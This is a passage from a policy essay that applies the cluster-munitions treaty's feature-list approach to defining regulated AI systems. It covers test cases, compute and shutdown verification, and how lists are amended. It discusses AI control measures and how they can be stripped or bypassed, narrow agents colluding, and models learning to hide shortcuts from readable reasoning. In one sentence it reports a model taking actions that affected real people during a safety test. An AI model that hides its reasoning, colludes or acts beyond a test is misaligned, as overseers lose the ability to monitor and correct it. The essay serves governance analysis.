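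Bengio and colleagues' argument supports the lenient rule for loss of control, but not for misuse. They accept that someone could use a Scientist AI to design a biological weapon or tailor propaganda, even though it has no goals of its own. A law against both harms needs features that address each, just as the Convention requires features against both area effect and duds. Although Bengio and colleagues think restricting one of the three parts of agency would be enough, they restrict two in their own design because agency comes in degrees and safety work needs redundancy.

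The ban on writing code is meant to keep excluded systems from doing AI development, which Anthropic's safety policy treats as a danger in itself. Readable reasoning matters because many models work through a problem in text before they answer, and a supervisor may notice a dangerous plan in that text. Bengio and colleagues want people to be able to question each step of an AI's explanation, as scientists do when they review one another's papers.

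Shutdown mechanisms are already common in treaty proposals. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include kill switches among their controls on AI hardware, and three include licences built into a chip's basic software. Such a licence could work like a submunition's self-deactivating feature. The chip would stop when the licence expired, much as the submunition's electronics stop when its battery runs down.

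### Five test cases

The table applies the clause to five cases in which every model took more than 10²⁴ operations to train. It assumes that developers run the protein model, the chat assistant and the coding agent on their own servers, can shut them down there, and store any reasoning these systems write out.

| | One domain | Human approval | No code | Readable reasoning | Shutdown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
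| Protein-structure model | yes | yes | yes | yes (writes none) | yes | excluded |
| Chat assistant without tools | no | yes | no | yes | yes | covered |
| Coding agent | no | no | no | yes | yes | covered |
| Open-weight chemistry model | yes | removable | removable | removable | removable | excluded at release |
| Team of three excluded agents | each yes | each yes | each yes | each yes | each yes | unclear |

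The protein-structure model predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It was trained on sequences and known structures and outputs only the positions of atoms, so it can't operate equipment or write a program. Excluding it is probably right. But a similar model that designs new proteins could help someone make a toxin, and it could have the same five features. The legislature would therefore have to choose domains for the annex that are safe as well as narrow.

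The developer could also easily lose the exclusion. If it added a language model so that biologists could type requests in English, the system would no longer have learned from only one domain and would become a covered system.

It is difficult to define readable reasoning in a way that works for both kinds of model. If the clause required readable reasoning behind every answer, the protein model would not qualify, because all its calculations are numerical. The clause therefore applies only to reasoning that a system writes out. But a language model could then meet the requirement by doing all its reasoning in numbers that nobody can interpret.

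The chat assistant can only reply to its user, which would count in its favour under Aguirre's approach. The clause covers it because it was trained on text on every subject and can write code. The stricter result seems right, since autonomy is easy to add. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could turn even a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and having ordinary software carry out the answers. If the software also reported the results back, the AI and the software together could keep track of their own situation. A programmer could turn a chat assistant into an agent in the same way.

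A coding agent writes and runs programs, usually without asking first. A cautious developer could make it ask before every command, and a legislature could list programming as a domain. Only the ban on code would then keep the agent within the definition. That ban is crude, because it also covers an agent that maintains a payroll system. However, people train AI models with the same programming languages and tools that they use for other work, so no feature of the agent distinguishes AI research from payroll maintenance. A clause based on whether the developer intended the agent for AI research would define the system by purpose, with the same weakness as the Convention's air-defence exclusion.

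Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. Suppose a company publishes such a model for chemistry, and it plans experiments and operates laboratory equipment once a person approves each step. The model has all five features when it is published, but a user can then delete the approval step and the shutdown mechanism and retrain it to write code. The clause covers the altered copy, but the regulator may never learn that it exists. Constantin notes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it.

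An army could also refit a shell to carry more submunitions, but it would need a factory and have to alter every shell, while one person can strip the safety features from a model and publish the result for everyone. To address this, a drafter could count a feature only if removing it would take at least, say, a tenth of the computation used to train the model. An approval step would never meet that test, because deleting it takes no training. In practice, the clause would then cover every open-weight model above the threshold.

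### Model, system or team

The team in the table has three agents. One predicts protein structures, one plans chemical syntheses and one orders laboratory supplies. Each has all five features. Together they could do much of the work of designing and making a new substance, but the clause has no rule for agents working together.

A drafter has to decide whether to classify the model, the system built around it, or a group of systems that pass work to one another. The choice is hard because the relevant features belong to different things. The range of training data is a property of the model, an approval step is part of the surrounding software, and a shutdown mechanism may be part of the building where the system runs.

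OpenAI's safeguards are an example. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out separate measures for research, internal use and public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says that the company trains its models without an internet connection, that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that a model's output ends within 35 seconds when somebody orders a research job to stop. OpenAI's *Safety* news page also lists Control Room, a tool announced on 9 November for tracking and stopping "AI workloads".

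These controls act on jobs running on the company's computers. If thieves copied a model to another data centre, the controls would not go with it, whereas a submunition carries its self-destruction mechanism with it. Thirty-five seconds may also be a long time for a large team of agents. If 1,000 agents each took one action a second, they would take 35,000 more actions after the order to stop.

The exclusion might work best if it applied to a deployment, meaning a particular model running in particular software at a particular facility. An inspector could then find all five features in one place, as with an artillery shell, and the exclusion would lapse if the developer changed any part of the deployment. But if 200 companies ran the same model on their own computers, there would be 200 deployments to check.

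The clause also needs a rule for teams of AI systems. It could count systems as one if they exchange outputs without a person approving each exchange. The three laboratory agents would then cover three domains and lose the exclusion, while ten copies of the protein model could work together and keep it. This is like counting all 40 Skeets in the CBU-105 instead of the four in each canister. It leaves a similar gap, because agents owned by different companies could cooperate by email without anyone having assembled a team.

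Requiring a person to approve each exchange would help only if that person had time to think. If a team submitted 5,000 requests in an eight-hour day, a single supervisor would have less than six seconds for each.

Bengio and colleagues also warn that narrow AI systems could collude, so a team of them might be dangerous even if each one had all five features. A drafter could therefore also require features of the team, such as a maximum number of agents or a stored record of every message between them. An inspector could check either without testing how the agents behave.

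### Testing the premises

The case for a feature list depends on five premises, all of which hold fairly well for smart submunitions:

1. The harm comes from features that people can identify.
2. The features stay the same after the maker finishes the product.
3. An inspector can establish them without testing how the product behaves.
4. A product with all of them is safe enough.
5. Makers can build useful products that have all of them.

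*Identifiable features.* Both harms of a cluster shell come from its submunitions, but it is harder to trace an AI model's dangerous abilities to a part of its design. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, to limit its misuse. Constantin reports that in Moonshot's test, where models try to exploit real software flaws, the released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with the material and 33.3 per cent for the previous model, K3.

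Removing the material therefore reduced the model's successes by only about a tenth, and it still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. This is probably because exploiting a flaw takes many of the same skills as repairing one, and the model learned those from ordinary programming. An inspector could confirm that the training data contained nothing about cyberattacks and still know little about whether the model could carry one out. Moonshot had the fairly modest aim of not pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent. Removing data may be more effective for facts that a model cannot work out for itself, such as unpublished details of a pathogen.

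*Stable features.* Unlike a stored shell, an AI model can change after release, and some hardware could make the changes harder to control. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) examines neuromorphic systems, which imitate the brain by computing with brief spikes. These systems can keep learning during use, so their parameters never reach a final state that an inspector could certify. A device trained only on heart rhythms at the factory might later learn something else from its surroundings.

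A drafter could add a sixth feature, that the system's parameters cannot change after release. This would deny the exclusion to every system that keeps learning, including some useful ones. It would do little harm at first, because the portable health monitors that Kashif and colleagues mention would probably be far below the compute threshold anyway.

*Features that need no behavioural test.* The format of a system's output is probably the closest AI equivalent to the number of submunitions in a shell. A model that can produce only the positions of atoms cannot write an email, whatever it has learned, and nobody needs to test it to confirm this. A Scientist AI would similarly produce only probabilities. But for a system that produces text, "cannot write code" is a claim about ability, and the feature list was supposed to avoid the need to prove that an ability is absent.

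An inspector could also examine the objective that developers used in training. Bengio and colleagues explain that a classifier trained only to match its data has no goal, but one that gives twice as much weight to one category has a preference. An inspector could see this difference in the training code. By the same reasoning, a language model trained only to predict human text has no goals. Yet it can still pursue a goal that a user writes into its instructions, so the training objective alone does not determine how the finished system will act.

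How well readable reasoning reflects what a model is doing also depends on training. If a developer penalised a model for writing about shortcuts in its reasoning, the model might learn to take them without mentioning them. Its reasoning would still be readable and so meet the requirement in the illustrative clause, but it would be a worse guide to what the model was doing. The clause would also have to require that the developer did not reward or penalise the reasoning during training, and an inspector would have to check this in the training records.

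*Sufficient features.* A shell with nine submunitions can cause at most nine submunition explosions, even if every sensor fails. The five AI features make serious harm less likely, but none of them limits its size in this way, so the protection they offer is much weaker. If a protein-design model gives one person a workable toxin design, that person can send it to thousands of others.

For this reason, Bengio and colleagues do not rely on design alone. They would use a second Scientist AI as a guard, which would estimate the probability that an answer could cause harm and withhold the answer if the risk was too high. The guard would have to be at least as capable as the system it checked. This may be a good safeguard, but a regulator would have to measure how well the guard performed, because its presence alone would be little evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues add that the risks also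 call for legislation and international treaties.

Armies already had useful products, SMArt 155 and BONUS, when the negotiators wrote the Convention's list. Of the five AI cases, only the protein model clearly qualifies for the exclusion and stays qualified. Even a Scientist AI would not qualify, because it would answer questions on any subject, so the clause would cover a system designed to be safe. The clause's only feature about AI development is the ban on writing code, which a Scientist AI would pass even though one of its three intended uses is to help researchers build more capable AI.

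A Scientist AI was also still mostly a research plan in 2025, and researchers had tried the underlying methods only on narrow problems and with fairly small models. For now, a feature list looks practical for specialised scientific tools with restricted output, but for very few systems that produce ordinary text.

### What it costs to cover new designs by default

Many of these problems make the clause cover too much, but there is a good reason to accept that. A new design normally lacks at least one listed feature, so the law covers it until the legislature decides otherwise, and its developer has to make the case for excluding it, as weapon owners did in the Oslo Process. The usual result of a mistake is therefore an unnecessary audit. The clause would still exclude a dangerous system that has all five features, but there should be few of those if the annex lists only safe domains.

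Erring toward a broad definition does more harm when the law imposes heavier duties. An overly broad definition did little harm to most states at the Dublin negotiations, but few governments would be as unconcerned about one that covered chat assistants and coding agents, which their own companies and officials use. Covering nearly all of these products would be tolerable if their developers only had to file a report, but a ban with the same definition would remove them from the market. A feature list of this kind therefore suits light duties better than heavy ones, although the Convention used its list to define a ban.

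A rule that covers everything unfamiliar also gives no credit for safety measures that are not on its list. The CBU-105's precise guidance does not count under the Convention, and a Scientist AI's lack of goals does not count under the illustrative clause. The compute threshold makes this worse because more computation counts as a sign of danger under the broad rule, while Bengio and colleagues expect it to make their system safer and more accurate. A company would face the same duties for a Scientist AI as for an ordinary agent, so the law would not encourage it to choose the safer design.

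The council in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* could approve a new design without waiting for anyone to amend a list. But any six of its 15 members could block approval, and five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The draft also has a default that favours developers. If a government reports a planned training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run is approved, though the agency can extend the deadline.

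The defence also works only if the broad rule covers the new design. Elbit's single-warhead shell probably falls outside the Convention's broad rule, and AI models can fall below a fixed compute threshold as training becomes more efficient, even if no one is trying to evade the law.

The broad rule is meant to catch radically new designs, but it could also miss some of the most unusual ones if they run on unfamiliar hardware. Kashif and colleagues argue that compute thresholds do not work for neuromorphic systems, which perform few conventional operations. The gap is not yet urgent, because the models involved are still small. In one benchmark they describe, IBM's brain-inspired NorthPole chips ran a language model with three billion parameters, about a thousandth as many as Kimi K3. The test used four-bit whole numbers, so a law that counted only floating-point operations would have missed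 much of the work. The illustrative clause therefore counts operations in any number format, but a drafter would still have to decide how many operations to count for each spike in a neuromorphic system.

Lowering the threshold would bring smaller models back within the definition but would also make the rule harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden computing capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail as the relevant facilities get smaller. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which had identified facilities housing only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it had looked only for large sites.

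If the broad rule stops covering capable models, the exclusion stops influencing how companies build them. A developer whose model is below the threshold does not need the exclusion, so it has no legal reason to add an approval step, keep the model's reasoning readable or install a shutdown mechanism.

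## Checking the features and revising the list

A developer has little reason to add an approval step or a shutdown mechanism if nobody can check whether it did. A list of such features also loses its value if nobody can update it as the technology changes. The Convention on Cluster Munitions has rather weak provisions for checking features and revising its list, but this has hurt it less than it would hurt an AI law.

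### How parties check one another's munitions

Counting and weighing the submunitions in an opened shell takes a few minutes. The electronic features are harder to check, as Jenzen-Jones found with Russia's SPBE-D, because the examiner has to trace the circuits or get the maker's documents.

The Convention does not give foreign inspectors the right to open the shell. Under Article 7, each party reports to the UN Secretary-General within 180 days of joining, and by 30 April every year after that. The report covers the type and quantity of all the party's cluster munitions. It also includes technical details of each type, such as dimensions, fuzes, explosive content and colour photographs, mainly so that clearance teams can recognise what they find.

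The reports cover only cluster munitions. If a government wrongly decides that its shell has all five features and is therefore excluded, it will leave the shell out of its report, and other parties will not see the details that would have shown the mistake.

Under Article 8, a party that doubts another's compliance can send it a Request for Clarification through the Secretary-General, and the other party has 28 days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the requesting party can take the matter to the next Meeting of States Parties, which decides whether to consider it and may then suggest ways to resolve it. The meeting could set up stronger procedures, but the treaty itself contains no routine inspections. Under Article 10, governments that disagree about whether a weapon qualifies for the exclusion can take the dispute to the same meeting or to the International Court of Justice,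 though the article leaves the choice of means to them.

Campaigners and arms researchers fill part of the gap by studying sales brochures, military budgets and photographs of remnants. This works fairly well because a shell hidden in a depot harms nobody, and firing it leaves casings and duds for others to find. Using a secret AI model may leave no such traces, and a rival government may fear the model even before it is used. Governments that agreed to limit AI would therefore probably want more than annual reports.

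### Checking training compute

Ansari's April 2026 hardware study found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on compute figures that developers reported. None had an independent technical way to check those figures.

A regulator can compare a developer's figure with a cloud company's billing records. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10²⁴ operations, but the records list 10,000 H100 chips rented for 60 days. At 40 per cent of top speed, those chips would have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the developer would have to explain what the rest were for. But a cloud company's records don't cover the developer's own data centre or chips rented elsewhere. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open language model, could in theory have been hidden by splitting it into 58 runs of 10²² operations each.

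Software can also recognise AI training from a computer cluster's power use and network traffic. In one set of tests on ten kinds of model, it was right 95 per cent of the time. But the conditions were favourable, a limitation these tests share with the Norwegian trials of the M85. Nobody has systematically tested whether the software still works when an operator disguises the training.

Ansari rates 20 hardware-based methods by how close they are to use. The table gives some of those most relevant to a feature list.

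| Method | What it would show | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | how many chips a customer used, and for how long | usable now |
| Inspection of a data centre | which chips are there | usable now |
| Timing signals between a chip and known servers | roughly where the chip is | needs engineering |
| Tamper-resistant counter on the chip | how many operations it performed | needs research |
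| Proof of training | whether the declared run produced this model | needs research |
| Cryptographic keys held by several governments | that all of them approved a run | speculative |

The H100 has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they can be reached through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. Governments can require such mechanisms only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari estimates that this may last until between 2032 and 2036.

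These ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead. Still, he seems right that governments should pay for the research now and avoid passing laws that assume it has already succeeded.

### Checking data, tools and shutdown

Training data is harder to check than compute because an inspector has to look at the contents. Sampling the files might confirm that they contain only protein sequences, but the developer could have trained the model on other files as well. Proof of training is meant to show whether this happened. The developer saves copies of the model's parameters at intervals and records the data used between them. A verifier then reruns the training for some of these intervals to see whether the recorded data leads from one copy to the next. Researchers have not yet made this method secure and efficient enough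 for the largest training runs.

Inspecting training data also threatens secrecy the most. The data can include medical records, banking data and trade secrets, and a competitor would learn a great deal from how a company selects it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let inspectors read the data on site, with their access logged, and forbid them to take storage devices away. But its technical body would have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. That might be acceptable in a treaty that halts the race between their companies, but it would give companies a strong reason to resist a law that only requires audits.

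Secure areas inside chips might eventually let a developer prove a claim about a training run without revealing the data. The H100 has such an area, but when Ansari wrote, the technology did not work across several chips. The largest training runs use thousands of them.

Tool access is a setting in the software around the model. An inspector can read the setting and try to make the system act without approval, but the operator could change the setting the next day, or show the inspector one model and run another. A continuous log of the system's actions would be better evidence. Unlike a compute figure, it would also record what customers asked for.

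Ansari's September study of models in use suggests that much of the technology for this exists, but mostly for use with operators who cooperate. Of 20 ways to monitor, verify or control a running model, 15 relied on technology that commercial providers already used. None was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself. Anyone able to retrain a model could remove controls built into it, although controls in the surrounding platform could survive. A second rater independently scored seven of the 20 and agreed on five, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

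Shutdown is the easiest feature to check because an inspector can order a test and time it. Koopmanschap and Barten treat cutting the power to a whole facility as a reliable last resort, even when monitoring leaves doubt about what the chips are doing. Cutting the power stops only the copies of the system running in that facility.

All these checks require the inspector to know where the computers are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and that perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. They could not rule out a deliberately hidden facility with the capacity of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of its top speed, the largest such facility would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

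Scher and colleagues would allow challenge inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in any one country. But each inspection would need the consensus of an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. This is a serious weakness, even though both countries would keep using their own intelligence services.

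Permanent inspectors would have precedents. Scher and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, and that American regulators keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Such monitoring would be excessive for a law with light duties, where company records backed by penalties for false statements would probably be enough.

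### Four ways to change a list

The convention's amendment procedure, which Canada cited in Dublin in response to worries about future weapons, is slow. A majority of parties, 57 of the 112, must first support holding an amendment conference. Two-thirds of the parties voting there must then approve the change, and it takes effect only when a majority of all parties have formally accepted it.

An amendment binds only the parties that accept it. If the parties lowered the limit from fewer than ten submunitions to fewer than five, a shell with six submunitions and all the other features would become a cluster munition for the states that accepted the change and stay lawful for the rest. A government that owned such shells could keep them by not accepting the amendment.

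Other instruments put the parts most likely to age where somebody can change them without reopening the whole text.

| Instrument | What can change | Who decides | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | any provision | two-thirds of the parties voting | parties that accept the change |
| EU AI Act | compute threshold | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | all developers under the Act |
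| Chemical Weapons Convention | lists of chemicals | the members, advised by an Executive Council | all members |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | compute thresholds, cluster size, limits on research | head of the technical body for 30 days, then the Executive Council | all members |

Article 51(3) of the AI Act gives the Commission the power to adjust the threshold. Ansari notes that the Act contains no formula for doing this automatically, so somebody has to decide each time that the threshold is out of date. He also cites research that found such updates lag behind improvements in algorithms.

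The draft by Scher and colleagues goes furthest, letting the head of the technical body change a threshold at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it. Many of the draft's details would go into annexes, following the example of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

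### The chemical weapons lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lists chemicals in three schedules in an annex. In October 2018 Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed additions, according to the decision text published by the Government of Canada. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, had evaluated the proposal by mid-December. The members adopted it in November 2019, together with a Russian proposal. China Daily reported that these were the first changes ever made to the annex.

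The additions included Novichok nerve agents, one of which attackers had used in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The annex had gone unchanged for 22 years, although the members could change it fairly quickly, and even after the attack the change took more than a year.

Novichok agents were still illegal during the delay. OPCW's *Science For Diplomats Annex on Chemicals* (2019) explains that the schedules identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The treaty itself defines them by the general-purpose criterion, under which every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is held for a purpose the treaty permits, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The treaty text reproduced by NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical, however made, that can kill, temporarily incapacitate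 or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes.

A waterworks may store tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the same chlorine is a chemical weapon if an army releases it to kill. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* stresses that the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits purposes rather than the chemical itself, and that prohibition is the default. A newly invented poison is therefore not exempt just because nobody has listed it.

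OPCW describes how the schedules group related chemicals into families, which can cover close variants not named individually. Inspections depend on these lists, but according to NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, verification also extends to plants that make certain unlisted organic chemicals. The Convention on Cluster Munitions has no similar provision for weapons outside its list. Its five features decide whether a weapon is legal, so an outdated feature could make a dangerous weapon lawful, whereas an outdated schedule mainly leaves some factories with fewer inspections.

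### Whether "permitted purpose" works for a general-purpose model

Al Ramiah and colleagues use the chemical treaty as one of their models in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). They argue that its mixture of declarations, inspections and enforcement works even where harmful uses are hard to tell from legitimate ones. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) takes the opposite view of AI, calling it "structurally impossible" to restrict either civilian or military AI while permitting the other, because both use the same models, training methods and hardware.

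That goes too far, because the chlorine in a waterworks is also identical to the chlorine in a weapon. The general-purpose criterion exists for substances like this, and it works because there is usually physical evidence of a person's purpose. A few grams of nerve agent may be for testing gas masks, but several tonnes are too much for that, and chlorine loaded into shells is not for treating water.

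An inspector can learn much less from a general-purpose model. A security company and a criminal gang might give the same model identical instructions to look for weaknesses in a bank's network. Only the company would have a contract giving it the bank's permission, and an inspector could not discover that by examining the model. Laws can still use a purpose test to punish the gang, as laws against hacking already do, but the test does not help a regulator decide whether the developer should have had the model audited before releasing it.

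The test would probably permit too much if applied to developers. A company that trains a chat assistant does intend to sell one. If that counts as a permitted purpose, nearly every commercial model is excluded from coverage. If it counts only when the company has also ruled out serious misuse, the company must again prove that its model lacks dangerous abilities.

The condition about types and quantities has a rough equivalent in training compute. A company that said it was building an assistant for ordering spare parts, but trained it with 10²⁶ operations, would need to explain why it used so much. Checking compute could therefore expose a false claim that a system is narrow. It would not constrain a developer that openly says its model is for everything, since more compute is always consistent with that purpose. It would also do little about copying, because one set of parameters can serve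 any number of users, whereas a chemical plant has to make more poison to supply more attackers.

The criterion also doesn't account for harm that nobody intends. Claude Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people while the UK AI Security Institute was using it for a safety test, a clearly permitted purpose. A law meant to address loss of control cannot rely on the good intentions of whoever holds the model.

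Gupta and Reddie nonetheless want to regulate AI by its intended use and foreseeable effects. They draw on the weapons reviews required by Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, in which governments consider a new weapon's effects and circumstances of use as well as its physical make-up. This approach suits a targeting system that an army orders for a particular job. But people can foreseeably use a general-purpose model for almost anything they do with text, so under a purpose test legislators would still have to decide which of these models to inspect.

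The chemical treaty's separation of prohibitions from inspections is easier to borrow. A law could prohibit certain uses of AI, whatever the system's design, and use compute and a feature list only to decide which developers face inspection. A gap in the list would then mean a missed inspection, but the harmful use would still be illegal.

### Lobbying and uncertainty

If officials can change the list easily, companies have a reason to keep asking for changes. The maker of a protein-design model would want its field added to the annex of safe domains. A large company might press for a required feature that only its own systems have, much as the word "electronic" in the Convention favoured some countries' submunitions over others. Ansari warns that centralised control over computing could let established AI companies capture the regulator and could be used to suppress academic and open-source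 research.

Similar pressures would affect decisions about when to relax a treaty's limits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects companies to work towards meeting whatever condition the treaty sets, regardless of its purpose, while others might spend money to keep the limits in place after they are no longer needed. A precise condition is easier to verify but is usually a less accurate guide to risk. Leaving the judgement to a council of experts could improve accuracy, but governments may weigh unemployment against catastrophe differently from the experts and resent being overruled. An expiry date is simple, but lobbyists would know exactly when to act.

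Written criteria for changing the list could limit the lobbying. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* lists what members must consider before adding a chemical to Schedule 3, including whether anyone has used it as a weapon, how toxic it is and whether industry makes it in large quantities. People can still lobby under criteria like these, but more of the argument is then about facts that others can check.

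Revisions also create uncertainty for companies. If a regulator lowered a threshold from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁴ while a company was halfway through a run of 8 × 10²⁴, the company would have to abandon the work or accept duties it had not planned for. The law could avoid this by applying changes only to runs that start at least six months after the announcement. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, it falls by about 40 per cent in six months, which is usually acceptable in exchange for predictability.

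Officials need a faster way to tighten a rule in an emergency, and the 30-day power in the draft by Scher and colleagues is a reasonable template. Loosening a rule should take longer, because if officials do it by mistake, a developer may publish a model that nobody can recall. A mistaken tightening only delays a company's work by some weeks.
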